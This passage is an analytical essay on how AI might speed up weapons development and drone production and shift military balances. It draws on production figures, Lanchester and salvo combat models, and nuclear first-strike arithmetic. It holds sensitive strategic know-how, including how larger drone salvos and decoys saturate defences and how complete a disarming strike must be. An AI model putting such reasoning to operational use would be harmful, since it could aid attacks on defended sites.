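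By December the US National Security Agency, which breaks and protects codes, had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research, according to a New York Times report relayed by Digg in *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research, NYT reports* (2026). On 5 December the companies published their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*, which did not announce a pause. They had told the government about weaknesses they had found, which they said posed no immediate threat to the public. They had also restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping to develop new attacks.

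Cryptography is the clearest case so far of AI research producing something of military value by itself. It is a poor model for drones, which have to be built and tested in flight. But a forecast based only on factories and test ranges would miss cryptographic advances entirely, as would a rival that relied on satellite photographs.

### A century of progress in a decade

The boldest forecasts are about technology as a whole. William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), consider "a century's worth of technological progress in a decade" likely if AI development continues without an agreement to slow down. Rendall and colleagues quote this forecast and also cite a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI experts. More than half of those surveyed gave at least even odds that technological progress would become more than ten times faster within five years of AI outperforming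 people at most tasks.

Fearon objects, as Rendall and colleagues also report, that even brilliant ideas still have to go through procurement and production, and that organisations then have to learn to use them. The drone programme shows how strong this objection can be. If testing and approval still take four years, the programme can be at most 2.5 times faster, however good the AI. A tenfold speed-up would require cutting those four years to less than one.

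Both could still be right, because overall progress can speed up by more than any single project does. Ten times as many projects could run side by side, each taking 4.6 years. A state might then develop a new drone, a new jammer and a new missile in the time it once needed for part of one programme. Fearon's objection applies here too, because this would require many more test ranges and technicians. Several parallel programmes could alarm a rival more than one very fast programme, since the rival would have to answer several new weapons at about the same time.

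Fearon's argument is most convincing against forecasts of a sudden, overwhelming advantage, but it is less reassuring about the next ten years. A programme that takes 4.6 years instead of ten still gives a rival less than half the expected time to respond, and a state that kept up that pace could develop two generations of a weapon while its rival developed one.

The calculation can also test more specific forecasts. Pimpale estimates that a state with a large enough lead in AI would need two to five years before it could disarm a nuclear rival. If the systems would normally take ten years to develop, on the same schedule as the drone, five years is barely possible with much faster thinking. Two years would also require simulation to replace nearly all the testing. The state would have about five months to build the weapons in the five-year case and about five weeks in the two-year case.

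### Reading software speed-ups as weapons speed-ups

Applying a figure from software to a whole weapons programme is a common error. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's contributors added eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. It would be a mistake to divide the drone's ten years by eight and expect it in 15 months.

More code isn't the same as more research, according to a July analysis by METR (2026). The analysis suggests that, if the new code is as good as the old, coding agents have at least doubled what a researcher gets done. Doubling the speed of the thinking work in the drone programme would shorten the programme to seven years. The eightfold increase in code would therefore have sped up the drone's arrival by a factor of about 1.4.

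METR's November estimate is just as easy to misuse. It describes how fast Anthropic's models are improving, not how fast an engineer using them can design a wing. In a weapons forecast, it is mainly useful as a warning that the models available halfway through the programme may be far better than those available at the start.

Some weapons, however, can be improved without new hardware, and an estimate that ignores this will understate how much time AI saves. The rising state already has 100,000 drones and might write software that lets them fly as a swarm. Suppose that project would normally take two years and 90% of it is programming and simulation. If AI makes that part ten times faster, the software is ready in about four and a half months, and the state can load it onto its existing drones. The threatened state could do the same for its million drones if it has AI of similar quality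 and notices in time that it needs to.

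## Estimating how fast a smaller drone force could outgrow a larger one

The rising state has to build another 900,000 drones to match its rival's numbers, however good its software is. It already has a working drone, so it could start at once. How long it would take then depends mostly on its factories and their suppliers.

In mid-2026 Ukraine was making about 500,000 small attack drones a month, a rate that would produce 900,000 in less than two months. American companies were delivering similar drones to one large military programme at roughly 2,500 a month, and at that rate 900,000 would take 30 years. The gap comes from how many drones each government has ordered and how fast suppliers can fill the orders, not from design knowledge, which engineers in both countries have.

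### When the smaller fleet draws level

A fleet one tenth the size of its rival has to double about 3.3 times to match it. If the rival is also growing, only the difference between the two growth rates closes the gap:

**Months to draw level = 3.32 ÷ (1/a − 1/b)**

The rising state's doubling time in months is a, and the threatened state's is b. If the threatened state only replaces the drones it loses, 1/b is zero. For a different starting gap, 3.32 becomes the base-2 logarithm of the larger fleet's starting size divided by the smaller's.

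| Rising state doubles every | Rival stands still | Rival doubles every 24 months | Rival doubles every 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 40 months | 80 months | Never |
| 6 months | 20 months | 27 months | 40 months |
| 3 months | 10 months | 11 months | 13 months |

The threatened state's response matters most when the rising state builds up slowly. If the threatened state doubles its fleet every two years, a rising state that doubles its own every three months overtakes it only about six weeks later than it otherwise would. A rising state that doubles every year takes twice as long to overtake as it would if the threatened state's fleet did not grow.

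Doubling times also don't show how quickly factories have to raise their output. To grow from 100,000 drones to 1 million in 20 months, the rising state has to build 100,000 in the first six months and 500,000 in the last six. Ukraine makes 500,000 in a month, so a determined country could build that many in six months. It would be harder to raise monthly output about tenfold in 20 months, as this growth requires. At the pace of the first six months, reaching 1 million would take four and a half years.

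### Adding the research time

If the rising state wants to mass-produce a new drone that AI helped to design, the estimate must include research time as well as production time. In the research calculation, a ten-year programme took 4.6 years with much faster thinking, and 1.9 years if simulation also replaced nearly all the testing. Adding 20 months of production to the longer time gives about 6.3 years. If the fleet doubles every three months, production takes ten months, and adding that to the shorter time gives about 2.7 years.

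Both totals assume that the threatened state's fleet stays the same size throughout. If the fleet doubles every two years from the day the research begins, the gap is much wider by the time production starts, and the totals become about 8.3 and 3.1 years.

Research takes up most of the time in these totals because the assumed production is fast. If the fleet doubled only every two years, production alone would take 6.6 years, longer than either research programme. The totals also assume that the old drones remain useful and that the factories can switch to the new model without a pause. If the new drone made the rising state's old ones worthless, that state might start with a first batch of 1,000. Reaching 1 million would take ten doublings, or five years if the fleet doubled every six months, although many of the threatened state's drones might also be worthless by then.

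### What countries produce now

The figures below are estimates by officials, and they count different things.

| Country | Output or capacity | Time to make 900,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Ukraine | 6–7 million small attack drones in 2026 | Under 2 months |
| Russia | About 4 million drones a year in late 2025 | Under 3 months |
| China | Probably able to make more than 8 million a year | Under 6 weeks |
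| United States, estimated capacity | 100,000 a year in 2025 | 9 years |
| United States, deliveries to one programme | About 2,500 a month in 2026 | 30 years |

The Ukrainian figure comes from Travis Metz, who runs the Pentagon's main programme for buying small drones (Reuters, *Pentagon says US industry still years from matching Ukraine’s wartime output*, 2026). It counts only first-person-view (FPV) drones, which a pilot steers by video. President Zelensky puts total output at 10 million drones a year and wants to reach 20 million (Struck-Feshchenko, *Zelensky Says Ukraine Produces 10 Million Drones a Year*, 2026).

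In late 2023, Zelensky first pledged that Ukraine would make a million drones in a year. Ukraine made about 2 million in 2024, and on Zelensky's figures output has since doubled every 10 or 11 months. Growth measured from 2022 would look far faster, but Ukraine made so few drones then that the rate would be a poor guide to how fast a large industry can grow. The more cautious estimates, 4 million in 2025 and 6–7 million in 2026, imply a doubling every 15 to 21 months. So a country fighting for its survival, with plenty of foreign money, seems to have doubled its output more slowly than the rising state would have to.

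Deliveries to one buyer can grow faster than production, because the buyer can take a larger share of what factories already make. Powers (2026), in *Ukraine's drone production jumps 370% in 2026, says defense ministry*, reports that deliveries to Ukraine's procurement agency grew almost 3.7-fold in a year, doubling about every six months. That is an increase of almost 270%, not the 370% in the headline, and it measures what one agency received rather than total production.

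Ukraine may be a real case of a smaller force overtaking a larger one. Russia had the advantage in FPV drones early in the war, but in June Ukraine's commander-in-chief, General Syrskyi, claimed a 1.5-to-1 advantage over Russia, according to ArmyInform's *Ukraine holds 1.5-to-1 FPV drone advantage over Russia* (2026). Syrskyi has an obvious interest in making this claim, and the ratio may describe drones at the front more than national output.

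The drones' range also matters. If the invented states were far apart, an analyst should count only the drones that could reach the other side. Ukraine makes about 300 long-range drones a day and plans to make 1,000, according to Militarnyi's *Ukraine Plans to Launch 1,000 Long-Range Drones Per Day Against Russia* (2026). The current rate is about 110,000 a year, less than 2% of its FPV output.

The figures for Russia and China come from Dan Driscoll, the US Army secretary, in a November 2025 interview that the Jerusalem Post carried. Ukrainian intelligence had reported a Russian plan for 2 million FPV drones and 30,000 long-range and decoy drones in 2025, half of Driscoll's figure for Russia, according to the Kyiv Independent's *Russia aims to launch 2,000 drones towards Ukraine at once*. Both figures could be accurate, since one is a plan and the other is an estimate of everything Russia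 makes.

American Affairs' *No Solvency, No Security* gives a much larger figure for China, citing American analysts who suggest that it could convert its commercial drone industry to make a billion armed drones a year without slowing its economy. That is over a hundred times Driscoll's figure of "more than double" Ukraine's output, and close to the number of smartphones sold worldwide each year. An employee of Anduril, an American arms maker that would gain from higher US spending on drones, wrote the article. China dominates the supply of parts, so its capacity may well be several times Driscoll's figure, but an analyst shouldn't put a billion into a forecast without evidence that China could get enough motors, batteries and explosives.

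A weaker state could plausibly outproduce a richer one in drones, at least for a few years. Davis (2025) points out in *Drones and the Changing Character of War* that Ukraine could afford 4 million drones a year with only the world's 57th-largest economy. Each month, one Ukrainian firm was making more than 30,000 drones, while the entire United States was making 50,000 standard-calibre artillery shells.

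### American targets and American deliveries

The United States is itself trying to catch up in small drones, and its officials have set several targets:

- In November 2025 the Army expected to field at least a million drones within two to three years, according to Military Times (2025).
- The Drone Dominance Program, which Metz runs, began with a plan for some 340,000 drones, with the price falling from $5,000 each to $2,300, according to the War Department.
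- By March 2026 the programme's goal was more than 300,000 by 2028, as MeriTalk reported.
- In June it was more than 200,000 by 2027, at about $3,000 each, according to the War Department's *Drone Dominance Program Receives First Order, Gauntlet II Gets Underway*.
- In October the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, spoke of hundreds of thousands of one-way attack systems this year and millions in later years. Oliverio (2026), in *Pentagon needs $50B for mass drone production, Hegseth says*, describes a request for about $50 billion to support the effort.

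The Drone Dominance target fell by about 40% before most of the drones had been ordered, and deliveries on even the early orders are late. Eleven companies were supposed to deliver their first batches in full within four and a half months. After more than five months, they had delivered 13,440 of 22,320 drones, and only three companies had finished (Roblin, 2026, *Component Shortages Slow FPV Deliveries From Drone Dominance Gauntlet 1 Winners*). Some of the delivered drones were still waiting for inspection, so they could not yet affect the balance of forces.

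The Pentagon planned to buy about 60,000 more drones after a second competition in late summer (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon unveils top performers in latest ‘Gauntlet’ for Drone Dominance Program*). Two more main rounds should follow at intervals of about six months. On that schedule, the last order would come in autumn 2027, and some of those drones might not arrive until 2028.

An earlier Pentagon programme, Replicator, had a smaller goal, announced in August 2023, of fielding several thousand autonomous systems within two years. Seven months before the deadline, *The Pentagon’s ‘Replicator’ drone bonanza faces an uncertain future* (Robertson, 2025) reported doubts about what would become of the programme. No clear public total shows that it met its target.

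Announced totals can also overstate striking power. Newsroom America's *Pentagon Unit Delivers Over 25,000 Drones and Counter-Drone Systems to CENTCOM* (November 2026) reports that the unit sent US Central Command, which covers the Middle East, about 1,300 one-way attack drones and more than 24,000 defences against drones. A foreign analyst who read only the headline could overestimate this addition to American striking power nearly twentyfold.

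Money doesn't seem to be the main obstacle. At $3,000 each, the 900,000 drones the rising state lacks would cost $2.7 billion. The Pentagon's 2027 budget request includes $16.9 billion for buying unmanned systems, on top of the $50 billion.

Metz thinks getting from zero to 200,000 drones is much harder than growing further once a domestic industry exists. If so, extending the current American rate for 30 years would give a badly wrong estimate. The hypothetical rising state has already built 100,000 drones, so it may be past the hardest part.

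### How fast America built aircraft in the Second World War

The United States made about 6,000 military aircraft in 1940 and about 96,000 in 1944. That is a sixteenfold rise in four years, or an average of one doubling a year. Output roughly tripled in 1941 and more than doubled in 1942, but grew by only about an eighth in 1944. The aircraft were also getting heavier, so output by weight rose faster than the number of aircraft.

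If the rising state's fleet grew at that average pace, it would need 40 months to catch a rival whose fleet didn't grow at all. Drones are far simpler than bombers, which is a reason to expect faster growth. But American factories had advantages that a modern state may lack. According to American Affairs, Ford could build B-24 bombers in huge numbers partly because they shared materials and processes with its cars. Ford also put all of the assembly under one roof. Modern weapons seldom resemble consumer goods so closely, although small drones are closer than most.

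The same article describes Wright's Law, which an aircraft engineer formulated in 1936. Under this law, the labour needed per aircraft falls by the same percentage each time output doubles. The Drone Dominance Program seems to rely on a similar effect. Its orders were to grow from 30,000 to 150,000 drones per round while the price per drone fell from $5,000 to about $3,000, a cut of about 20% for each doubling of the order.

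A design can speed up a build-up by making the weapon easier to build. Anduril says its Barracuda missile takes half as long to make as competing weapons and uses half as many parts. If AI found a way to build a drone without its scarcest component, that might speed up the build-up more than doubling the drone's range would.

### Factories that AI runs

Davidson and Hadshar (2025), in *The Industrial Explosion*, estimate how much AI could raise physical output overall. In the first stage they describe, AI directs human workers. It watches their work through cameras and microphones, advises them in real time and plans production for whole firms. The estimate multiplies three gains:

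- Ordinary workers become about as productive as the best, which doubles output.
- Average firms become as well run as the top ones, which triples it.
- People whose office jobs AI has taken over move into manual work, which doubles it again.

The product is twelve, rounded to a one-time gain of about tenfold. Suppose the rising state's factories make 50,000 drones a year. At that rate, closing the gap would take 18 years, or 1.8 years with ten times the output. The gain would have to reach the makers of motors and batteries as well as the assembly plants, and workers would have to accept constant monitoring and change jobs in large numbers. A government might manage this quickly in wartime, but a tenfold gain within a year or two looks very optimistic.

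In the second stage, robots replace the human workers and build more robots. Davidson and Hadshar estimate the doubling time in two ways. The first uses American manufacturing, which adds about half as much value in a year as its buildings and equipment are worth. If all that output were more buildings and equipment, the stock would double in about two years. They expect better management by AI to cut this to a year or less.

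Their other method starts from a humanoid robot that costs $100,000 and does the work of six people earning $40,000 a year each, so it would pay for itself in five months. Building new factories for the robots raises the doubling time to one or two years, and cheap AI labour lowers it to about one year. They put less weight on this method.

The main text gives an initial doubling time "on the order of a year", but the appendix concludes with "a few years". If drone output grew in step with the robots, a tenfold rise would take 40 months at one doubling a year and 80 months at one every two years. The number of robots in the world most recently took six years to double. Davidson and Hadshar call their work a rough research note and say they are less confident than usual in its methods and conclusions.

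They also expect growth to accelerate as robots become cheaper to make, with doublings eventually taking days or weeks. But this would have a limited effect on the drone gap at first. They estimate that the growth rate doubles after every one to five doublings of the robot workforce, so starting from a one-year doubling time, the first tenfold increase would take between 1.8 and 3.3 years. That increase could begin only once robots could do nearly all physical work, which they expect to happen after thinking is automated.

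### What runs out first

A factory can finish only as many drones as its scarcest part allows. If suppliers can provide motors for 80,000 drones a month, batteries for 60,000 and warheads for 20,000, the state can build only 20,000 armed drones a month, however efficient its assembly line is.

The American programme is short of sensors, motors, batteries, chips, speed controllers and navigation systems. Roblin attributes the late deliveries mainly to a shortage of versions that meet US rules, which forbid Chinese components. Owen West, whose unit runs the programme with a Pentagon test centre, had warned the Senate that the first order of 30,000 drones might strain component makers. The Pentagon then tightened its rules on American parts in July. New suppliers are emerging slowly. *Global Ordnance and Sparkz target US drone battery production in 2027* (Singsit, 2026) describes one attempt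 to make drone batteries in the United States.

Ukraine and Russia build millions of drones from cheap Chinese parts, so their growth depends on China continuing to sell to them. A rising state that imported its motors could have to halt its build-up within months if the supplier stopped selling. An analyst should find out where that state's parts come from before using Ukraine's growth as a model.

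Replacing a supplier may also mean replacing that supplier's own suppliers. Small electric motors usually contain magnets made with rare-earth metals, and batteries need graphite. According to American Affairs, China controls 88% of the world's rare earths and 59% of its synthetic graphite. Davidson and Hadshar guess that shortages of materials will not hold back growth in the long run, because economies have always found substitutes. They may be right over decades, but a 20-month race leaves much less time to open a mine or redesign a motor.

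Explosives production could be as hard to scale up as electronics production. Russia has been making about 4.5 million large artillery shells a year, while the United States and Europe, though far richer, have together been making 1.3 million. A drone needs a smaller charge than a shell, but a million drones would compete with artillery for the same materials.

Staffing also limits how many drones a state can use. If each drone needs its own pilot, a state with 20,000 trained pilots can fly at most 20,000 drones at once, whether it owns 100,000 or 1 million. Swarm software would raise this limit, but crews would still have to transport, charge, arm and repair the drones.

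Stored drones also lose value because batteries age, rivals learn to jam particular radio links, and designs improve quickly. In the first American competition, only 24% of drones flew 10 kilometres. In the second, about six months later, all 11 models that took the long-distance test flew 15 kilometres.

If half of any fleet became useless every two years, the threatened state would have to build about 29,000 drones a month just to keep its million. If it built none, it would have about 560,000 left after 20 months. The rising state could match it then with 560,000 of its own, even while losing drones at the same rate. A large stockpile therefore protects a state much less than its size suggests if no active factories are replenishing it, and a small fleet with busy factories may consist mostly of the latest models.

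## Judging what a larger or better drone force can win

Even if the rising state matched its rival's million drones, its generals wouldn't know whether they could win a war, because the result would also depend on how many drones each side could use at once, how good the drones were and what they were attacking. Simple combat models give rough answers, but the answers differ so much that an analyst has to decide which model fits the fight.

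### Numbers against quality

In 1916 the British engineer Frederick Lanchester published equations for battles in which both sides use aimed fire. *A Generalization of Lanchester's Model of Warfare* (2021) restates them. Each side loses units at a rate equal to the number of enemy units multiplied by their quality, meaning how many opponents one unit destroys per hour. A side's fighting strength is then:

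**quality × number²**

Under Lanchester's square law, a force twice as large is four times as strong, because it does twice the damage per hour and can absorb twice the losses. Suppose 2 million drones fight 1 million of equal quality. Counting in millions, their strengths are 4 and 1. The difference is 3, and its square root gives the number of survivors, about 1.73 million. The larger force destroys the entire smaller force and loses only 13% of its own drones.

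Lanchester's linear law covers fights in which the larger force can't concentrate its extra numbers, as when soldiers with spears meet in a narrow pass. It also covers unaimed fire into an area. Under this law, a force's strength is its quality × its number, so 2 million drones fighting 1 million of equal quality would win with 1 million left.

If both sides' drones were equally good, the rising state's 100,000 would lose to a million under either law. They would destroy about 5,000 enemy drones under the square law and 100,000 under the linear law. The table shows how much better the rising state's drones would have to be for an even fight.

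| Rising state's fleet, against 1 million | Quality needed, square law | Quality needed, linear law |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 times | 10 times |
| 200,000 | 25 times | 5 times |
| 400,000 | 6.25 times | 2.5 times |
| 1 million | Equal | Equal |

Under the square law, multiplying the number of drones adds more strength than improving their quality by the same factor. Making 100,000 drones ten times better adds only as much strength as expanding the fleet to about 316,000.

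A recent simulation gave results closer to the square law than the linear law. In *Scaling and Trade-offs in Multi-agent Autonomous Systems*, Clark, Mudrik and colleagues (2026) sent 50 to 100 attackers towards a valuable target, with 30 to 400 defenders trying to stop them. Doubling the number of attackers doubled the number of defenders needed. Doubling the attackers' rate of fire raised the number needed by about 52%, compared with 41% under the square law and 100% under the linear law.

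Weapon range mattered too. By their formula, stopping 50 attackers would take about 83 defenders with the same weapons, or about 99 defenders that fired twice as fast but had only two-thirds of the range. When the defenders' range was very short, the number needed rose by a factor of 10 to 100, probably because the attackers could fly around them. A single figure for "quality" can hide a short range.

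### How many drones can fight at once

In both laws, a force's size is the number of drones that are fighting. Suppose the threatened state has pilots for only 20,000 of its million drones, while the rising state has swarm software that can fly all 100,000 of its drones together. The rising state would then outnumber its rival five to one in the air.

The threatened state could keep launching replacements, and if both sides' drones were equally good, it would still win in the end. But under the square law, the rising state could fight it to a draw with drones about twice as good if the replacements came in separate waves, or four times as good if they arrived continuously, rather than 100 times as good. An analyst who compared only the stockpiles would badly underestimate the rising state.

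### Getting through a defence

Lanchester's equations have no place for shooting down an incoming weapon. Hughes (1995), in *A salvo model of warships in missile combat*, added one for ships that fire missiles at one another in bursts, or salvos:

**Units disabled = (accurate shots − interceptions) ÷ hits needed to disable one unit**

Suppose an air base can stop 900 drones in one attack, and two hits disable a parked aircraft. An attack by 900 drones disables no aircraft. With 1,000, the attacker gets 100 through and disables 50 aircraft. With 1,100, it gets 200 through and disables 100, so making the attack 10% larger doubles the damage. If the same 1,100 drones came in two equal waves and the defenders reloaded in between, none would get through.

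Decoys make the attack cheaper. If 440 of the 1,100 drones carried no warhead and the defenders couldn't tell which, about 120 armed drones would still reach the base.

The defender also has to protect every place the attacker might attack. If drones cost $1,000 each and interceptors cost $3,000, adding 200 drones to an attack costs the attacker $200,000. Placing another 200 interceptors at each of 50 bases to stop them costs the defender $30 million, or 150 times as much.

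Davis makes a similar point with real weapons, comparing American SM-3 interceptors, which cost more than $15 million each, with Houthi drones that cost at most $20,000. The SM-3 is meant for ballistic missiles, so this comparison overstates the problem. Cheaper defences include jammers, nets, guns and small drones that ram other drones. Kryzhanivska (2026) reports in *Ukraine Drone Brief* that Ukraine's largest private delivery company now shoots down Russian long-range drones.

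Weapons that use energy instead of ammunition could help most against a large salvo. *Performance Evaluation of High Power Microwave Systems Against UAVs* (2025) says that interceptors are costly to use against swarms and limited by ammunition, and it cites successful American demonstrations of microwave weapons. Davis notes that lasers and microwaves need so much power that they mostly protect fixed sites and large ships. If a few microwave weapons raised the number of drones the air base could stop from 900 to 5,000, an attack by 1,100 would fail completely. An analyst should therefore find out what energy weapons the threatened state already has.

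In the salvo model, the side that fires first also has an advantage. According to Davis, Hughes found that a weaker but well-dispersed fleet could destroy a stronger one with a single unanswered salvo. If drones could likewise destroy a rival's drones in storage, each government would have an advantage if it struck first, and that kind of advantage can make any peaceful settlement unstable.

### Where drones don't fit the models

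Lanchester assumed that a unit can fire and go on fighting, but most attack drones destroy themselves when they hit. If drones mainly rammed one another, each hit would destroy one drone on each side. A fight between 2 million and 1 million drones would then leave the larger force with about 1 million, as under Lanchester's linear law, rather than the 1.73 million expected under his square law.

Most small attack drones are used against vehicles, guns and people rather than other drones, so a state could win the contest between drones and still fail to take a town. Lanchester's basic equations also leave out reinforcements, whereas Ukraine's factories add about half a million small drones a month.

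The salvo model treats an attack as one burst, but drones can circle for an hour or keep coming for a week. It also assumes that neither side wastes a shot, but several drones may hit the same aircraft while others find no target.

More elaborate models don't remove these problems. *Modeling Large-Scale Adversarial Swarm Engagements using Optimal Control* (2026) calculates a "critical defender count", the smallest number of defenders that will almost certainly keep a target safe, and finds that this number depends on which model of losses it uses. These models are better for identifying which assumption matters most than for predicting who would win.

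### What swarm autonomy adds

In a true swarm, drones would exchange information, reassign targets after losses and change their behaviour as a group. Militarnyi's *Drone Swarms* (2026) calls a hundred drones on pre-programmed routes a large salvo rather than a swarm.

This could make a force more effective in several ways:

- **Fewer pilots.** If one person could direct 25 drones, 20,000 trained operators could fly 500,000 at once instead of 20,000. Under the square law, that would make the force in the air 625 times as strong.
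- **Resistance to jamming.** A drone that finds its own target doesn't need a radio link that an enemy can cut.
- **Simultaneous attack.** Drones that time their own arrival can all reach a target together, which matters greatly in the salvo model.
- **Recovery from losses.** The surviving drones can take over the tasks of those that the enemy shoots down.

A drone force can depend heavily on its communications links. In November 2026, new speed restrictions on Starshield, an American satellite communications service, disrupted the Ukrainian crews who intercept Russian drones. After three days, every mission that used the service had reportedly failed, according to Kryzhanivska.

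By late 2026 armies were using parts of this technology, but mostly on a small scale. The Ukrainian Ministry of Defence's *Multi-drone control* (2026) describes a system in which an operator marks an area on a map and software plans routes for a group of drones. The drones fly without satellite navigation, and the operator takes manual control of each one only in the final minutes. One battalion doubled its cargo deliveries within a month. Delivering cargo is easier than attacking a defended position, and the system still needs secure communications.

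Militarnyi reports that Ukrainian strike systems divide reconnaissance and attack between drones and adjust after losses without a separate human command each time. But these groups contain between three and 25 drones, while Russia launches hundreds of long-range drones in one attack. In August there was no public evidence that the Russian drones reorganised themselves in flight.

Russian drones have since become more autonomous. On 2 December Russia struck Kyiv with drones that used autonomous guidance, and some of its designs can find, select and hit targets without an operator, as Kryzhanivska reports. But the drones are not necessarily better coordinated, so a thousand of them selecting targets independently might all select the same one.

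Paul Scharre, who led the team that wrote the Pentagon's first policy on autonomous weapons, expects a shift to swarm warfare over several decades. In an October 2025 interview with the podcast host Luisa Rodriguez, he said the dramatic change would be more in command and control than in the physical technology. If he is right about command and control, the shift may come sooner, because armies can update the software on existing drones much faster than factories can replace the drones. They would still need trials to learn whether they could trust the new software.

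### What drones have done in Ukraine

Ukrainian officials have attributed about 70% of casualties in the war to drones, but such figures are hard to check. Drones film their own hits, which makes their victims easier to count than those of artillery. Drones also find targets for artillery, so some casualties result from both.

Vehicle losses support the same conclusion. Davis cites reports that small attack drones caused half of Russia's T-90 tank losses. An army can buy more than 130 of these drones for the price of one Javelin anti-tank missile. Even if only one in ten hits its target, that is at least 13 hits.

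Individual advantages rarely last. Each side often adapts to the other's innovations in less than 12 weeks, according to Davis. When jamming improved, for instance, drone makers changed frequencies, added relay drones or guided drones through long fibre-optic cables, which jamming doesn't affect. An advantage that the threatened state already knew about could therefore disappear long before the rising state finished a 20-month build-up.

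But those 12 weeks usually begin when the enemy first faces the weapon. A state that kept a new swarm secret until it had a large stockpile might get most of the benefit in one campaign. Azerbaijan won in Nagorno-Karabakh in only 44 days.

Mass use of drones has mostly made the front in Ukraine harder to move. An attacker has to gather troops and vehicles before an assault, and drone operators can see them gathering. Davis describes how an infantry company can take a position and then lose it because the soldiers gathered there are an easy target. Armies therefore stay spread out until they have suppressed the enemy's drones, concentrate briefly to attack, and spread out again.

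Drones have also made up for Ukraine's shortage of infantry, and machines increasingly hold its front line, as Livingstone (2026) reports in *‘We don’t have infantry’*.

Ukraine's claimed 1.5-to-1 advantage in small attack drones allows a rough test of the square law. Under that law, the advantage would make Ukraine's drone force 2.25 times as strong as Russia's, and if the war were only a battle between drones, Ukraine would win with about three-quarters of its fleet intact. But the Russian front had not collapsed by November, which suggests that analysts should not forecast territorial gains from a moderate lead in drones.

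### Would more capable AI bring decisive victories?

In *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence*, a 2025 paper for Perry World House, the political scientist Alex Weisiger thinks that even very capable AI would still face the old obstacles of war. A well-prepared defender spreads out, hides and gives up ground slowly, and "all the intelligence in the world cannot reason around" such a defence. AI might find the way through with the fewest losses, but those losses would still be heavy.

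Weisiger adds that opponents learn to be unpredictable, so even a perfect planner would sometimes lose. Germany's defeat of France in 1940 depended on the French and British not noticing in time where the main attack was coming. An AI could have identified that plan as the best available, but it could still have failed. Winning battles also doesn't settle who governs afterwards, as the United States found in Afghanistan and Iraq.

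Fearon, in the volume by Kreps and colleagues, guesses that AI would help defenders more than attackers once several states had it. It would improve firepower and targeting, and attackers are easier to hit because they have to cross open ground. He also expects AI to improve cyberattacks on military systems. Commanders who weren't sure their own systems would work might be less willing to start a complicated operation.

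The opposing case is that autonomy could remove many of these obstacles, because they come from human limits. Drones would not have to gather before an attack as people do, since they could take off from a thousand scattered places and meet only at the target. A government might accept losing thousands of robots crossing open ground, even though it may not accept losing thousands of soldiers that way. And if AI could rewrite a swarm's software overnight, a defender who needed 12 weeks to adapt would always be behind.

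Weisiger accepts that superhuman speed might let swarms overwhelm local defences, and that the features of war which now protect defenders "might no longer pertain". But he argues that the other side would respond, as both sides do in Ukraine. Any system that gave one side a large advantage would become the enemy's main target, so the attacker would need a constant supply of new machines.

That answer is weaker if AI also speeds up the factories. If a state could replace its losses ten times faster than its rival, it could keep attacking long after a normal army would have to stop. Fearon himself suggests that AI's most important military effect may come from making one state's defence industry radically more efficient than any other's, though he thinks this would depend more on politics and organisation than on AI.

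Some early evidence suggests that robots can attack on the ground. In November, Russian sources reported an assault near Lyman by 28 armed Ukrainian ground robots, some carrying grenade launchers and anti-tank weapons (Defense Express, *Russian Sources Report Large-Scale Ukrainian Ground Robotic Assault Near Lyman*). But that force was far smaller than an army, and heavy ground robots still need people to recover them when they break down.

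Weisiger and Fearon seem more likely to be right when both sides have similar technology. The war in Ukraine supports their view, but it can't show what would happen if only one side had large autonomous swarms. A rising state whose AI programme succeeded would be closer to that one-sided case, and its advantage might last for months if its rival couldn't copy the software.

The fast-shift case assumed that the threatened state's chance of winning would fall from 60% to 20%. Evidence from Ukraine suggests a smaller fall in a war over a well-defended land border where both sides have equally good drones. Attacking first would still be the better choice if the chance fell below about 53%. A drop to 20% is more plausible if only the rising state has working drone swarms, or if the war is over something easier to take or destroy than a defended border.

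### The most exposed targets

Large warships are exposed because a navy has few of them and needs years to replace each one. Wills (2022) describes Hughes's view that ships' staying power, or ability to take hits and keep fighting, has declined since the Second World War. Scharre notes that Ukraine sank or damaged warships worth hundreds of millions of dollars with drone boats that cost a few tens of millions, largely neutralising Russia's Black Sea Fleet. Ships far out at sea are safer, since small drones can't reach them and larger ones cost more.

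Air bases don't move, and many aircraft stand in the open. In June 2025 Ukraine smuggled 117 small drones deep into Russia and attacked several bases used by long-range bombers. The drones did not operate as a swarm. The operation took 18 months to prepare and relied on surprise, so it would be hard to repeat once Russia knew the method. Shelters, decoys and scattered airfields would reduce the danger if a government started on them in time, and it could build many of them within a couple of years.

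Fearon worries that China could use AI-improved targeting to disable American forces in the western Pacific early in an attack on Taiwan. He thinks mobile launchers, submarines and dispersed bombers would make this much harder. A defender needs time to put these in place, so it matters how quickly the targeting improves.

Small states without nuclear weapons may have the most to fear. They have little territory to give up while they adapt, and perhaps only a few critical bases and power stations. If such a state can stop 5,000 drones in a day, the rising state could overwhelm it with a small part of its original 100,000. Fearon expects AI to bring military gains mainly against such states, or over marginal territory. A nuclear-armed rival might therefore see its smaller allies in danger several years before its own territory is.

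## Testing whether the lead would reach the rival's nuclear deterrent

Losing an ally would be a serious defeat for a nuclear power, but the state would survive. A rival's drones threaten the state's survival only if the rival can also escape nuclear retaliation or is willing to risk it.

Even a small nuclear arsenal can protect a weak state. North Korea's economy is about a thousandth the size of the American and South Korean economies combined, yet neither country can safely invade it. In the volume by Kreps and colleagues, Fearon compares a conflict between major powers without nuclear weapons to a wrestling match, which the bigger, stronger side wins. Nuclear weapons make the conflict more like an auction, where each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. The weaker side can win if it cares more about the outcome, as it probably would if its survival were at stake.

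Nuclear weapons give less protection to interests abroad. Goldstein and Salib (2025) argue in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI* that if the United States lost a race to AGI, it might be unable to stop Chinese expansion in the South China Sea, because it couldn't credibly threaten nuclear war over it.

### How complete a first strike would have to be

Suppose the threatened state has 300 nuclear warheads, and the rising state has a 99% chance of destroying each one, independently of the others. On average, three warheads would survive, and the chance that none would is 0.99^300, or about 5%. The table shows how these figures change with the size of the arsenal and the quality of the attack.

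| Warheads | Average survivors at 99% | Chance that none survives at 99% | Average survivors at 99.9% | Chance that none survives at 99.9% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.5 | 61% | 0.05 | 95% |
| 300 | 3 | 5% | 0.3 | 74% |
| 1,000 | 10 | Under 0.01% | 1 | 37% |

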